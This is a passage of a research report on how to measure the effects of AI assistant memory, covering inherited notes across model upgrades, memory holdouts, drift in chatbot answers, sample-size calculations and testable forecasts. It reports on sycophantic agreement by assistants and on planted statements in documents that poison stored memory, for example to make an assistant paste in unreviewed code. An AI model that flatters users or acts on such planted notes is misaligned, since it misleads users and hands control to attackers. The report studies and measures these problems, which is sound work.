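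A replay cannot reproduce everything that a new model would do in use. It reuses the old questions, but a user might have asked different ones after months with a different assistant. It also keeps the memory notes fixed, while in a real account the new model will start writing its own.

### Notes written by one model and read by another

When an assistant is upgraded, the new model starts with notes that the old one wrote. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) measured how this affects accuracy. They invented 48 histories with 160 questions each, using random codes as answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small open models, one Llama and one Qwen, each compressed the histories into notes. Each model then answered the questions once from its own notes and once from the other's.

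Accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points when Qwen inherited Llama's notes and rose by 9.9 when Llama inherited Qwen's. The likely reason is that Qwen took better notes, since in an earlier check its notes kept 85.6% of the evidence that the questions needed and Llama's kept 64.5%. The average loss across both directions was below the five-point threshold that Goyal and Ray had set in advance, so a tester who looked only at the average would have concluded that swapping models hardly matters.

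How much it matters which model wrote the memory depends on the memory's format. When the software had to file every fact in a fixed structure that both models shared, swapping the writer changed accuracy by 0.04 points. *ContextFact* (2026) tested all 25 pairings of five writers and five readers, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about long conversations. Changing the reader moved accuracy by 6.8 to 8.1 points, while changing the writer moved it by only 0.7 to 1.9. However, *Rosetta Memory* (2026) compared seven commercial models and found that unprocessed notes were much easier for a model to use when the same model, or a closely related one, had written them. A fixed format probably reduces the writer's effect because it dictates what to record.

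*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) swapped the memories that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B had built while learning to recognise unanswerable questions. Some of the swapped memories worked less well than a model's own, but they often worked better than no memory.

A model can therefore keep influencing answers through its notes after the company has removed it. If the flattering GPT-4o helped write any notes between 24 and 28 April 2025, restoring its predecessor left them in place, and the restored model would still receive a note such as "User has a rare gift for strategy". The experiments on exchanged notes test whether one model can use another's memory, not whether it picks up the other's bad habits, so the size of this effect is unknown. It would be easy to measure by having a sycophantic version and a normal version write notes on the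 same conversations, then having the normal version answer from each set.

The timing of an upgrade's effects would also be misleading. The new model starts reading the old notes at once, then replaces them over the following weeks, so answers might jump on the day of the upgrade and keep changing slowly for months. The slow change would look like the effect of accumulating memory, although the upgrade caused it. A tester who still has the original conversations can check by having the old and new models each write a fresh memory from them, then giving both memories to the new model. This is hard without the conversations. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes by rewriting them, but this did not recover 90% of the accuracy that the new model had with its own notes in any of the 48 histories. Going back to the full history succeeded in 34 of 48 in one direction.

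The search step can cause the same confusion. Many systems find notes by turning each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and looking for similar lists. When Goyal and Ray upgraded the embedding model, converting the whole store to the new version raised accuracy by 11.9 points, while converting half of it added only 5.0. The half-converted system ran without an error message, so users would have seen an assistant that remembered some things worse than others, for a reason unrelated to the model's weights, the notes or anything the users did.

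### Leaving some users without memory

A memory holdout is a randomly chosen group of users for whom the company switches off the assistant's memory, while everyone else keeps it. Both groups get every new model and system prompt on the same day, so those changes cancel out when the company subtracts one group's result from the other's. In the invented example, the gap between the groups is 4 points under the old model and 12 under the new one. Each gap is the effect of memory under that model, and the 8-point increase on the day of the upgrade is the interaction between memory and the new model.

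This is the strongest design for studying real use, though only the company can run it at full scale, and it still has flaws. People without memory may get tired of repeating themselves and leave, so those who remain are unusually patient or have simple needs. Others may paste their own summary into each new chat, which restores much of the memory the company removed.

The two groups will also come to ask different things. The woman with the savings account may discuss her resignation with the assistant if memory is on, but might use it only for spreadsheets if memory is off. A higher rate of sycophantic answers in the first group could then reflect more conversations in which flattery is possible. That is a real consequence of memory, but fixing the notes would not remove it. To separate changes in the assistant from changes in its users, the company can put a fixed set of probes to both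 groups' accounts in read-only mode, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their office agents, and use the ordinary conversations to track how users have changed.

The holdout also has to be large, since detecting an interaction takes many more people than detecting either cause alone.

### Switching memory on and off in turn

With fewer people, each person can serve as her own comparison. This has been fairly easy in ChatGPT since 27 August 2026, when OpenAI began letting users choose whether a temporary chat is personalised, meaning that it can read their memory. Temporary chats never create memories and stay out of the user's history unless she saves them. A volunteer can therefore ask her own account the same question in both modes a minute apart, tossing a coin to decide which goes first. A model update is unlikely to fall within that minute, and the test adds nothing to her memory.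 The 2025 survey of logged-in accounts lacked this comparison.

The non-personalised mode also drops the user's custom instructions and plugins. If a volunteer has told ChatGPT to be blunt, that bluntness would disappear along with the memory notes, so she should clear her custom instructions and disconnect her plugins first.

Alternating over weeks is harder because the effect of one period can persist into the next, which researchers call carryover. Suppose memory raises the share of messages in which a user seeks reassurance from 20% to 24%, and half of the increase lasts through the following period. The share in that period would then be 22%, even with memory off.

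| Order | First period | Second period | Apparent effect of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on, then off | 24% | 22% | 2 points |
| Memory off, then on | 20% | 24% | 4 points |

The average of the two orders is 3 points, but the true effect is 4. The difference between the orders suggests carryover, but in a small study chance could easily produce or hide a gap of that size. A pause between periods helps only if the effect fades, and some effects won't. For example, a woman who has got used to asking the assistant before she asks her sister will still have that habit after the researchers change a setting.

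Turning memory off can have a carryover effect after it is turned back on. ChatGPT creates no memories while the feature is off, so after a month without it, the assistant's notes about the user are a month out of date. Its next answers may be worse than if memory had stayed on or had never existed.

Alternation therefore works well for studying the assistant's answers, because the assistant's memory can be emptied immediately. Separate groups are safer for studying lasting changes in people, which alternation measures poorly.

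### Comparing before with after

Often nobody has arranged any of this, and the only evidence is that the assistant behaved differently in June than in March. That comparison can mislead if the work itself has become riskier, as it had in the earlier example of the Enron employee's inbox. The product can also change without any announcement.

In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) measured how often that happens. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, he put the same questions twice a day to five set-ups on the consumer websites of Mistral, Google and Anthropic. Each chatbot scored 40 actions by recent US presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect, with a confidence from 1 to 5 and a short comment, and rated 15 hypothetical reforms. He used a new temporary chat for every run so that earlier conversations could not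 affect it. The subject has little to do with sycophancy, but the method would suit any fixed set of questions.

On 27 September, Mistral's private mode had a new name. The next day, the Think option was no longer in its old place, and the answers changed.

| Mistral's answers about presidential actions | 13–26 September | 27 September–12 October |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the comment, in characters | 31 | 90 |
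| Average size of the score, ignoring its sign | 3.20 | 2.50 |
| Confidence | 4.05 | 2.92 |
| Difference between the day's two runs | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Distance from the other chatbots' average | 0.85 | 0.51 |

Mistral had announced that it was merging two of its products, but its documentation does not include the name of the model used in the new one. Mistral also moved accounts over gradually, so a researcher who used the announced date of 22 September as the dividing line would have counted five days of the old system in the "after" period for this account.

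Two Claude models changed without any documented cause. On six days in September, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data, and on those days its comments were 16% longer and its ratings of the reforms were lower. On the one day in between when it gave the usual date, its answers were normal again. Claude Opus 5 became more neutral on five days in the week before Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5. It was about half a point less confident and called far more actions neither good nor bad, then returned to normal.

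If a tester had measured Opus 5 during that week, let a user's notes build up, and measured again in October, the assistant would have seemed to grow more confident and opinionated as it got to know the user. The same swing appears in Vasilyev's data, and notes can't explain it there because his chats had no memory. To avoid this mistake in a before-and-after comparison, the tester can ask a fixed set of questions every day, both without memory and in the account with memory, and discount any jump that appears in both.

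A sudden change can also look like gradual drift. To see how fast answers drift, Vasilyev compared answers given one day apart, two days apart and so on. For Mistral, the difference kept rising with the gap, from 0.67 points to about 1.0, as it would if something were slowly accumulating. The rise came instead from the single change of 27 September, because days further apart are more likely to fall on either side of it: 1 in 29 pairs do at one day apart, half at ten days and all at 25 days. Only the plot of daily averages shows that the change was a single step. Apart from such steps, the drift was small. On the presidential actions, answers 25 days apart differed by only 0.06 to 0.14 points more than answers one day apart.

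Companies can do the same monitoring with their own version histories. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic, the share of requests on which two successive versions choose a different outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the matter to a person:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_x\,[\,g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\,]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the outcome that version $t$ chooses for request $x$. $D$ ignores changes in what an answer says, so it would have missed the flattery of April 2025 unless somebody had defined "praises a bad plan" as an outcome. It also picks up ordinary variation between runs. Vasilyev ran Gemini twice on the same day with nothing changed, and the two runs gave different verdicts on whether an action was good or bad in almost 4% of cases. For a memory study, it would help to calculate $D$ once with empty memories and once with frozen snapshots. If a model update changes far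 more outcomes in the second case, the update and the memories are interacting.

### Has the user changed, or only the notes?

If a tester has ruled out the model and the software and traced a change in behaviour to the stored notes, the change still may not be a fault. The notes may have changed because the person did, and in that case the assistant is right to behave differently.

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system built to tell the two apart. In its example, a user likes detailed technical explanations, but in week six a sentence appears saying that she now wants short summaries without code. The same sentence could appear because she has moved into management, because she wants brevity in meetings and detail everywhere else, or because she was being sarcastic. Somebody could also have hidden it in a document that the assistant read, to make the assistant paste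 in code that nobody has reviewed.

Most memory software settles the matter with a simple rule, such as trusting the latest statement or trusting only what the user typed herself. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that looks only at the source of a statement and at how long ago something last confirmed the old belief. Let $a$ be the share of planted statements that the rule accepts and $r$ the share of genuine changes that it rejects. Then, against the worst attacker,

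$$a + r \geq 1 - \delta$$

where $\delta$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how different planted and genuine statements look in those two respects, when the attacker imitates as well as he can. If $\delta$ is 0.3, a rule that accepts only 10% of planted statements must reject at least 60% of genuine ones. The way out is to use more of the history, or to ask the user.

When a new statement conflicts with what CAPTURE has stored about the user, it can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to a certain context, replace it, set the claim aside until something confirms it, or ask the user, which it is allowed to do about once in twelve interactions. It also stores beliefs in three layers that fade at different speeds. At the published rates, ignoring other adjustments, a stable trait loses half its weight in about 69 days, a preference tied to one project in 7 days, and a passing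 goal in a day and a half.

In tests on 480 invented histories, planted statements changed CAPTURE's answers in 11.5% of attempts, and CAPTURE followed 83.5% of genuine changes. A rule that relies only on the user's own messages did worse on both measures (20.0% and 74.1%). A rule that favours recent statements followed slightly more genuine changes (85.7%), but planted statements changed its answers in 51.6% of attempts. Most of CAPTURE's advantage came from its training examples, since a simpler model trained on the same examples achieved most of the same improvement. CAPTURE's failure rate more than doubled to 24.7% when an attacker who knew the system searched for wording that would fool it, which made it no safer than the rule that relies only on the user's messages.

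Hossain and colleagues also tried it on real people. Forty participants used one fixed, neutral assistant for four to six sessions over two to three weeks and labelled the preferences it extracted. The researchers then replayed the same histories to every system, with planted statements added, so the users could not have caused any difference between the systems. CAPTURE beat the best simple method by 4.5 points, compared with 5.4 on the invented histories. The replay was easier than real use, though, because the participants' stored labels supplied a correct answer to every question the system asked, and the researchers wrote the planted statements themselves.

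Even this system would struggle with the savings example. Nobody planted the note "User has decided to quit her job", and no later statement contradicts it, because the woman stayed and told nobody. The only protection is that notes lose weight as they age. If the system had filed the note in March as a stable fact, it would keep about 41% of its weight after 90 days. If the system had filed it as a preference tied to her current project, it would keep almost none. Whether she gets bad advice in June therefore depends on how a small language model classified one sentence in March.

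To attribute an answer to memory, CAPTURE also generates the answer again without each note it cites, one note at a time, and measures how much worse the result is for the user. Notes that make no difference are dropped from the explanation. This is the paired test from earlier, run inside the product on single notes. It would expose the note about quitting if the assistant cited it, but it would miss an effect spread over many notes that push answers in the same direction. To find that effect, a tester has to remove groups of notes together or return to the empty memory.

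## How many people, and how much time, would a decisive study need?

A memory holdout can show that memory caused a change only if it includes enough people to distinguish that change from ordinary differences between them. Google DeepMind's five-day trial ended with about 330 people in each group. If memory shifts people's attitudes by $d = 0.05$, as the sycophancy trial roughly suggests, a trial of that size would miss the effect about nine times in ten.

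### From an effect size to a number of people

Suppose researchers switch memory on for $n$ randomly chosen people and off for $n$ others, then compare the groups' average scores. If scores have a standard deviation of $s$, chance alone moves the difference between the two averages by about $s\sqrt{2/n}$, its standard error. A true difference of $d \times s$ therefore spans $d\sqrt{n/2}$ standard errors. Setting that equal to $z_1 + z_2$ and solving for $n$ gives the usual formula for people per group:

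$$n = \frac{2(z_1 + z_2)^2}{d^2}$$

The term $z_1$ limits false alarms. At the 5% level it is 1.96, because a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction turns up 5% of the time when memory does nothing. The term $z_2$ allows for a true effect looking smaller than it is in a given sample. It depends on the study's power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. For 90% power $z_2$ is 1.28, and for 80% it is 0.84.

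Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations with 90% power at the 5% level requires $2 \times (1.96 + 1.28)^2 / 0.3^2$, or 234 people per group, rounded up. The last column below estimates the cost of paying participants for twelve weeks of weekday sessions, using Google DeepMind's rate of 20 dollars an hour and average session of 26 minutes.

| Effect size $d$ | People per group | Pay for both groups, in millions of dollars |
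|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 234 | 0.24 |
| 0.17 | about 730 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | about 2,100 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | about 8,400 | 8.7 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

The 0.17 in the table is the difference Google DeepMind found in how many workable paperclip suggestions people accepted. Planning a repeat around that number would be risky, because the original trial had only about a 59% chance of detecting a true effect of that size, and results significant at the 5% level in trials that small tend to overestimate the effect. If the true effect is 0.1, a repeat with 730 people per group would miss it about half the time.

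### Why Google DeepMind planned for 380

Akbulut and colleagues also chose 0.3 as the smallest effect they cared about and 90% as the minimum power, but they planned for 380 people per group, not 234. They got the larger number from 5,000 simulated trials that included their correction for multiple tests.

The formula assumes a single test. The trial had five research questions and compared two personalised groups with the control group, which makes at least ten tests. Dividing the 5% significance level equally among ten tests leaves 0.5% for each, which raises $z_1$ to 2.81 and $n$ to 372. The trial used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is that strict only when a single result stands out and becomes less strict as more do. The close match with 380 is therefore partly luck, but most of the gap seems to come from the number of tests.

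The trial was also smaller than planned. With 330 people per group and a 0.5% significance threshold, the smallest effect it could detect with 90% power was about 0.32.

Testing whether memory has a larger effect under a new model than under the old one takes many more people than testing for a memory effect alone. The study needs four groups, and its result is the difference between two memory effects, so it includes the sampling error of all four groups. Detecting a memory effect of 0.2 takes about 1,050 people in total, while detecting an interaction half that size takes about 16,800.

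### Harm to one person in a thousand

A severe harm, such as a suicidal crisis, either happens to somebody or doesn't, so the study has to compare two rates. With $p_1$ for the rate without memory and $p_2$ for the rate with it,

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Suppose that over three months 1 in 1,000 users has a crisis when the assistant has no memory, and 2 in 1,000 do when it has memory. To detect this difference with 80% power, a study needs about 23,500 people per group. The researchers would expect about 24 cases in the group without memory and 47 in the group with it, so the result would depend on about 70 people. In a trial with 330 people per group, there is a 37% chance that neither group would have any cases, even though memory doubles the risk.

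Seeing no cases is weak reassurance in a small group. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none among $n$ people is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the data leave plausible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A trial of 330 people that finds no cases of harm rules out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 0.9%. Even after such a result, a product with a million users could harm 9,000 of them. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people with no cases among them.

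For rare harms, researchers can study fewer people for longer. If the risk stays the same from month to month, a year of use would produce 4 cases per 1,000 people without memory and 8 per 1,000 with it. About 5,850 people per group would then be enough. That is a quarter of the people for four times as long, so the total amount of use hardly changes.

Recruiting people already at higher risk would reduce the number of participants needed even more. If the rates in the two groups were 1% and 2%, about 2,300 people per group would be enough. But the result would apply only to people like them, and researchers would have to step in at the first warning signs, which would change the outcome they were trying to measure.

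### What extra weeks add

Longer trials measure growth more precisely, up to a point. Let $\delta$ be the extra growth per session that memory causes, $\sigma$ the variation in one person's answers from session to session, and $\tau$ the amount by which people's true growth rates differ. With $k$ evenly spaced sessions,

$$n = \frac{2(z_1 + z_2)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{12\,\sigma^2}{k(k^2-1)}\right)$$

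For closeness in Google DeepMind's trial, $\sigma$ was about 0.8 of a step, and the published standard errors suggest that $\tau$ was very roughly 0.3. Suppose memory made closeness grow by an extra 0.05 of a step per session, a third faster than without it. Detecting that would take about 1,300 people per group with five sessions, 820 with ten, 765 with twenty and 755 with sixty. By then nearly all the uncertainty comes from differences between people, and more sessions can't reduce it.

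The better reason to run a long trial is that effects change over time. In the UK trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm assistants' lead in engagingness shrank by about 0.36 points per session, so a five-day version would have shown a lead of about 10 points. If the lead had kept shrinking at that rate, it would have vanished around session 31.

Stopping early can also hide an effect. People who discussed personal topics were more comfortable sharing personal information than people who discussed politics, by 4.2 points in the first week and 9.3 in the fourth. They also relied on the AI more, and that gap grew from 7.2 points to 10.1.

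Four weeks may still be far too short to measure the effects of memory. A new participant holding one session every weekday would need about 17 months to match the 364 sessions of the typical chat donor in the study by Min and colleagues. Researchers could avoid the wait by recruiting people whose assistants already have full memories and switching off memory for a random half. That design would measure the effect of removing memory, which may not be the reverse of the effect of building it up.

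### What extra weeks cost

In Google DeepMind's trial, 1,107 people completed the first session and 999 completed all five, so the trial lost 9.75% of them in five days. At that rate, a trial of twenty sessions would lose about 39%. The UK trial lost only 11% in four weeks. Google DeepMind removed anybody who missed a session, so the drop-out rate probably depends on a trial's rules as much as on its length. To finish with 2,100 people per group, researchers would have to start with about 2,360 if they lost people at the UK trial's rate, and about 5,650 if they lost people at the rate of the year-long Character.AI survey.

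Recruiting extra people doesn't make up for dropout if participants in crisis are more likely to leave. They would be among the 108 missing people, and the 0.9% limit covers only those who stayed.

Participants also use other assistants. According to surveys that Akbulut and colleagues cite, about a quarter of US adults and more than half of UK adults use AI daily. If a share $c$ of the group without memory gets the same effect from their own assistants, the measured difference shrinks from $d$ to $(1-c)d$, and the study needs $1/(1-c)^2$ times as many people. If half of them do, the study needs 8,400 people per group instead of 2,100. Akbulut and colleagues adjusted for outside use and their results held up, but outside use had little time to matter in a five-day study.

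A year-long study is also likely to outlast the model it tests. GPT-5, for example, was available in ChatGPT for six months. Researchers can avoid this by using an open model, but by the end of the study that model will be well behind the ones people use.

### What a company could do

A developer such as OpenAI could run any of these studies. 47,000 people is a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. Many users already have months of notes, and the company wouldn't have to pay them to keep chatting. It would still have to survey people about their lives outside the chats.

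Outsiders would have to trust the company's account of the result. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo reports that researchers complain that AI companies release only the usage data they choose. One of those researchers, Anka Reuel of Stanford, co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real AI conversations. To support memory research, such a platform would have to keep each person's sessions together.

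Anthropic concedes that AI labs' published analyses often address the labs' own questions, and that public collections of chats lean towards casual use. In spring 2026 it tried an alternative, described in its appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, each wrote questions for Claude to answer by reading about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only tallies and short descriptions of groups of similar conversations. Anthropic withheld or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of these groups, and the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings.

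One of Anthropic's sample questions is whether the assistant pushes back on the user at any point, which is close to what a study of sycophancy needs. But the tool samples conversations rather than people, and each study draws a new random sample, so the woman's sessions in March and June would appear together only by chance. This is partly deliberate. Anthropic argues in its privacy analysis that combining several studies is a poor way to identify anybody because each has its own sample and dates, and says it would revisit the point if it ever supported research that follows people over time. The tool also drops any group with too few users, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum substantially, so the results could omit a rare harm.

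The company could learn something without following individual users. It could switch memory off for a random set of users, label each conversation "on" or "off", and have the tool count how often the assistant pushes back in each set. With 125,000 conversations in each set and a pushback rate near 20%, it could detect a difference of about half a percentage point. Anthropic warns that Claude will always find a problem if it has to name one in every conversation, so the question given to the tool must allow the answer that nothing notable happened. This count would not show whether the gap widened for the same people over time.

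### What outsiders can assemble themselves

University researchers can pay a panel of participants, and the table above suggests they could afford to look for effects of 0.2 or 0.3, but probably not 0.05. They can also ask participants to switch memory off in their own accounts. If 30% ignored the request, the diluted effect would roughly double the number of participants needed.

Test accounts, which researchers open and fill themselves, are much cheaper because the sample is made up of answers rather than people. Detecting a rise in sycophantic answers from 20% to 24% takes about 2,250 answers in each condition. With 40 probes per account, that would be 56 accounts per condition if all answers were independent. But answers from the same account share a memory and so resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.05, the study needs about 166 accounts per condition. Asking each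 account the same questions with memory on and off would reduce that number. Test accounts measure only the assistant's behavior, so they can't show how users change.

Donated chats contain real notes and the real questions that followed, which no benchmark has, but they are hard to collect. Of 281 eligible people, Min and colleagues checked the donations of 203 and used 22. They needed only enough histories to build simulated users, so 22 of 281 is weak evidence of how many people would be willing to donate. The researchers removed identifying details, but long histories are still sensitive. The woman can share what she wrote about her manager and her sister without their consent.

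### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two companies began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some kinds of information, including customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

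On those terms, METR could probably ask whether Anthropic has ever switched memory off for a random group of users, and what happened. So far it has used the access to examine how much AI is speeding up the company's research, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The average results of a memory trial should be less sensitive than that evidence, though details of how the software writes notes might not be.

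OpenAI gives narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to the announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they can receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and records from monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. They mainly assess models during training and internal use, before public release, and none of the four has the job of studying users.

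Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months at OpenAI. That is long enough for a four-week memory trial, but the team will study whether models try to undermine their own safety controls. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that the assessments are very narrow in scope and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

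Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the most relevant task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of some of OpenAI's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Six weeks is too short to set up and run a trial with users, but Transluce's staff could check whether those tests ever put a real user's stored memories in the prompt, because the agreement lets them read documents and transcripts. Anything further, such as the results of a memory holdout, would need a new request, which OpenAI could decline. Transluce has said it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

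## Which measurements would settle the open forecasts?

Access to a company's data settles little unless people have agreed beforehand which result would change their minds. Four forecasts about memory are still open: that it makes assistants more sycophantic in ordinary use, that the risk keeps rising with the amount stored, that memory deepens users' dependence over months, and that an agent's stored beliefs shift the values it acts on. Most of the forecasters give no date or threshold. The testable versions below, including their dates and numbers, were written for this report, and the forecasters might choose others.

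### More sycophancy in ordinary use

Jain and colleagues nearly make this forecast when they warn that tests without context may significantly underestimate sycophancy in real conversations. The main doubter is OpenAI, which reported in May 2025 that it had no evidence of a broad increase in sycophancy.

Experiments have found large effects, but mostly on unusual cases. For example, Pulipaka and colleagues' sycophancy cases use notes that contain clearly false biases or extremely strong views. In Kelley and Riedl's multi-turn tests, personal details alone did not make a model significantly more likely to put a simulated user's immediate wants ahead of her long-term goal. Nor did they make it give up its position in a debate.

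*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test from Meta that counted agreement as a failure only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. The researchers generated 3,298 messages, each designed to draw an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented person, and gave them to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. Placing the profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

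In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, a stranger's profile made little difference. This strengthens the case that a profile's content matters, because Jain and colleagues had no such control for their 45-point rise. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues aimed each message at the person in the matching profile, so the profile was bound to be relevant, unlike most notes in a real account. They call the experiment a stress test and do not offer it as an estimate for deployed products.

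A testable version of the forecast is that, by the end of 2027, memory will raise the rate of inappropriate agreement by at least 2 percentage points in ordinary conversations with at least two of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a rise of 1.7 to 2.55 points when they gave the models a long conversation with an invented person and no profile. That setup is probably closer to everyday use than a profile that matches the question.

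The deciding study would turn memory off for some users who already have months of notes and leave it on for others. The company would keep the model unchanged for eight weeks and sample conversations from both groups. If the rate is 10% without memory, detecting a rise to 12% with 90% power requires about 5,100 graded replies per group. Many conversations would contain nothing to grade. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sampled up to 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and 12,759 contained a claim that the chatbot could accept or dispute. If such claims were equally common in the company's data, it would need to sample about 20,000 conversations per group.

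Users' own ratings would be a poor way to score the forecasts. When a Chatbot Arena user made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one 23 points more often than it was less agreeable. This difference was slightly negative in a dataset that sampled raters from five countries to study diverse values, so the result also depends on who rates and how researchers ask them.

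The graders should therefore be people or models that see neither the user's group nor the stored notes. The grading model that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built could do much of this grading. It judges whether the user's claim is valid, then rates the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

Hiding the notes does not fully blind a grader, because replies written with memory often mention personal details. The company can ask graders to guess each user's group. If they guess well, it can remove the details from a sample of replies and have those replies graded again. Graders also can't know what is true about a user, so the company should ask some users a week later whether the reply relied on anything untrue about them.

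A rise of at least 2 points that is clearly above zero would support the forecast. With a margin of error of about 1.2 points, the study could also show that any rise is smaller than 2 points, which would count against the forecast. The cause of a rise might still be unclear, since people with memory on may bring more personal questions. Rerunning the sampled questions on the same model with and without the notes would separate the effect of the notes from the effect of different questions. Because the model is pinned, the result would be only weak evidence about the next model.

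### A risk that keeps rising

In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that developers should treat memory safety as something that changes over time, and most of the violation rates they measured rose as the memory grew. Some results cast doubt on that trend. In the same paper, violation rates stayed roughly flat for short-term memory and levelled off for GPT-5.4 on one platform. In a small LessWrong experiment, doubling a set of notes by adding harmless ones made no clear difference to sycophancy.

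The Meta experiment adds another reason for doubt. The profile added 3.9 points of inappropriate agreement, instead of 7.0, when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding conversation separated it from the message. More stored text may weaken the effect of each note, even though it also adds notes that could do harm.

The memory-induced violation rate $q(\ell)$ is zero by definition when the memory is empty, so if memory does any harm, the rate has to rise at first. The forecast is only interesting if the rate is still rising at the sizes real memories reach, such as the 364 sessions of the typical chat donor. A testable wording is that, in at least one leading assistant by the end of 2027, $q$ on everyday questions is at least 1.5 times as high after 400 sessions as after 200. The ratio would be 2 if the rate grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and close to 1 if it had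 levelled off.

To test this, the company would recruit about 260 consenting users and rebuild each person's memory as it stood after 50, 100, 200 and 400 sessions. It would then test each snapshot with 40 questions drawn at random from those the person asked after the 400th session. At an everyday violation rate of 1%, the 40 probes that Al-Tawaha and colleagues used per snapshot would produce less than one violation on average. Distinguishing 1% from 1.5% takes roughly 10,400 answers at each session count, or 40 for each of the 260 people.

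At such low rates, most of an automatic judge's flags would be wrong. The judge in the office-agent experiments wrongly flagged about 10% of the answer pairs that a person thought were fine. If it erred as often on everyday questions and the true rate were 1%, only about one flag in eleven would be a real violation. The curve would then mostly show how the judge's mistakes changed with memory size, so people would have to check every flagged answer, about 1,200 per snapshot.

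Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the question and the retrieved notes before the agent answers, and predicts whether a violation will follow. On held-out probes it caught 97% of violations in the medical office and 98% in the university registrar's office. Judging by the published scores, about half of its alarms were false, and the share would be far higher on everyday questions. A company could still run it on ordinary traffic to estimate how often unsuitable notes reach the model, which is one of the two factors in $q(\ell)$.

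A ratio of at least 1.5 would support the forecast, and a plausible range entirely below 1.5 would count against it. The study should also count the answers that the notes made safer, which $q$ does not include, because a rise in $q$ matters less if the number of safer answers rises just as fast.

A plateau would be harder to interpret, because the product might search only recent notes or its software might have deleted most of the notes. The plateau would then reflect that product's design, and a competitor that searches its whole history might still show a rise. A rise up to 400 sessions also would not show what happens at 4,000.

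### Dependence over months

Li and colleagues hypothesise that persistent memory may tighten the loop between what a user says and how an assistant influences her. Kirk and colleagues had a similar concern, and varied memory in the four-week UK trial because withholding personal information from the AI might reduce attachment. Neither their results nor those of Akbulut and colleagues gave the forecast much support. Akbulut and colleagues write that researchers should test common assumptions about the power of personalisation before building safeguards on them.

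The four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI is also weaker evidence than it looked. According to Li and colleagues, its updated report found that neither the chatbot's voice nor the type of conversation significantly affected the outcomes it measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers had not randomised usage.

A definition of dependence shouldn't count every satisfied user. Kirk and colleagues draw on addiction research and define it as wanting something more while liking it less. They measured wanting by sadness at the end of conversations, and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was. Over four weeks, wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants.

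The 23.0% of participants who showed both trends is not alarming by itself. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants and liking fell for 41.1%, so if the two trends were unrelated, about 28% would show both by chance. The difference between randomised groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one, a gap of about 4 percentage points. When they compare people who discussed personal topics with a warm version to people who discussed politics with a cold one, the estimate is one extra person for every 11.

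One testable version of the memory forecast is that after six months of use, the share of people who want the assistant more but like it less will be at least 4 percentage points higher with memory than without it. A 4-point difference would be about as large as the effect of warmth in the UK trial. If 23% of people show this pattern without memory, the trial needs about 2,460 people per group at the end to detect a rise to 27% with 90% power.

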